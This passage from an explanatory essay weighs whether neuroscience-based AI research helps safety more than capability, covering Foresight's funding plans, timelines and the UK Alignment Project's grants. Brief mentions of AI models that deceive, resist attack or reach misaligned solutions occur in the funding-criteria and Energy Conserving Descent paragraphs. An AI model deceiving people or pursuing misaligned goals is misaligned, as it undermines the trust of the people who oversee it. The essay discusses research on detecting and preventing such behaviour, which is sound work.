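Rao warns that these are ballpark figures and that not all participants agreed on them. The working group on lo-fi emulation, for instance, thought that a comprehensive human model could take 20 years, almost three times as long as in the table. At $5 million a year, Foresight would need at least 400 years to pay for a detailed human emulation. It planned a $20 million program of grants and prizes, including $1 million for a lo-fi mouse brain, but these would cover only the early steps.

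The prosocial approach is the one Foresight could afford to fund. The group behind it wanted to combine two kinds of agent. One has internal needs to keep in balance, as an animal must keep its temperature steady. The other is based on attention schema theory, according to which the brain keeps a simple model of its own attention and uses the same machinery to understand other people's. The group planned to build a test of whether such agents help each other and avoid doing each other harm. It listed the risk that an agent might understand feelings without caring about them, which is also the main weakness of Yi Zeng's approach to empathy.

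### Whether safety would gain more than capability

Mineault and colleagues argue that NeuroAI has mostly tried to make AI more capable, and that it could instead improve safety "without dramatically increasing capabilities". The main dispute about funding such work is whether this is possible.

The objection is that a discovery about how brains learn is useful to anyone building AI, whatever the discoverer intended. The participants in Berkeley raised this themselves. Rao's table of risks includes, under brain-like AGI, the possibility that the same research program could speed up the development of unaligned AGI. The roadmap also offers some support for the objection. Its section on cognitive architectures aims for systems that are both safer and more capable, and Zador's section promises more autonomy. The speech models that learned from brain scans got better at recognizing speech, while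 the experiment on moral decisions found nothing. So far, then, the evidence from fine-tuning on language shows gains in capability.

One reply is that some paths have little to do with building stronger AI. Interpretability and better tests of whether a model makes human-like errors help engineers, but they help safety teams at least as much. This reply is good, but it supports only part of the roadmap.

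Another reply is that a brain-based system only needs to be safer than the alternatives, an argument Mineault and colleagues make about brain simulation. If companies are going to build AGI anyway, a somewhat safer kind would be an improvement, but only if it replaces the more dangerous kind. Companies already have very capable systems and have spent heavily on them, so they would more likely build a brain-based system alongside those systems or add its best ideas to them.

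The Berkeley group on prosocial AI hoped for a "negative alignment tax". An alignment tax is the performance a system loses by being made safe, so a negative tax means the safer system performs better. Companies would then have a reason to adopt it voluntarily. But this means accepting a gain in capability, which Mineault and colleagues wanted to keep small. A funder probably has to choose between methods that companies will want and methods that don't help them build stronger AI.

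Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that don't drastically increase capability, but they don't rate the eight paths by that criterion. Funders could require applicants to assess their own projects by it. A team that fine-tunes a model on brain data, for example, could measure ordinary performance as well as deception or resistance to attack, and report which improved more.

### Whether it would arrive in time

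The objection about timing is harder to answer. Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Something that doubles every d years grows over T years by a factor of

2^(T/d).

Over the seven years they consider for their main projects, the number of neurons recorded with electrodes would grow about 2.5-fold, and the number recorded with imaging about 21-fold. Computing for AI would grow between 340-fold and 16,000-fold. More neurons and more computing aren't equivalent, but the comparison shows that AI is likely to change faster than neuroscience.

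They reply that money could change the trend, and think a concerted effort could cut the doubling time for electrodes to two years. Electrode counts would then grow about 11-fold over seven years, which would still leave them far behind. They also point out that better recordings and brain maps would help neuroscience and medicine even if they did nothing for AI safety. This is a good reason for a health agency to pay for them, but a weaker one for a safety funder, which could spend the money on something that works sooner.

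AI could also speed up neuroscience. Proofreading is the largest cost of mapping a brain, and AI is getting better at that sort of work. But AI that can replace a million person-years of proofreading would have to exist before the map does, so the map would help least with the risks from that AI.

Amaranth seems to have taken the objection seriously. It later asked for ideas on neuroscience and safe AGI, assuming that AGI may arrive in about three years. Few of the eight paths fit that schedule. Detailed simulation would take too long, and so would an evolutionary curriculum, which nobody has started to build. Interpretability and fine-tuning on existing brain scans could produce results in time, as could small studies of social drives. It isn't clear which projects the request led to.

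A three-year horizon also weakens the argument for funding everything at once. The essay in The Transmitter calls for an "all-of-the-above approach" to ambitious neuroscience, but also says that scientists poorly understand many of the mental abilities most relevant to safety. A funder with decades to spare could reasonably back every approach and see which succeeds, but over three years the approaches compete for the same money and people, so the cheapest tests should come first.

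### A general alignment fund for comparison

The Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, is an example of alignment funding that doesn't start from neuroscience. It opened in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, new partners have brought this to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 teams applied in the first round and 60 won grants. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Canada, announced in February that two of its researchers were among the winners.

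Because the £27 million also has to cover later rounds, the average first grant must be below £450,000. That could still be several times a typical Foresight grant.

The UK AI Security Institute lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the fields it supported, but not neuroscience. Its announcement describes three of the 60 projects, none of which uses brain data. One is Yoshua Bengio's plan for an AI system that judges how reliable its sources are and has a second component check its hypotheses. In another, economists are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. Some of the other 57 may draw on neuroscience, especially those in cognitive science.

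The third project is connected to NeuroAI through its researchers, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who were already funded to study how networks learn as members of the Simons Foundation's collaboration on the physics of learning. The Alignment Project is funding them to find out whether that research can make AI safer. They are working on a training method called Energy Conserving Descent. With ordinary methods, it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a network will reach. The new method follows a known probability distribution, so researchers should be able to calculate how likely each kind of solution is. Silverstein and Ganguli will test the method at a larger scale and investigate whether they can use it to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.
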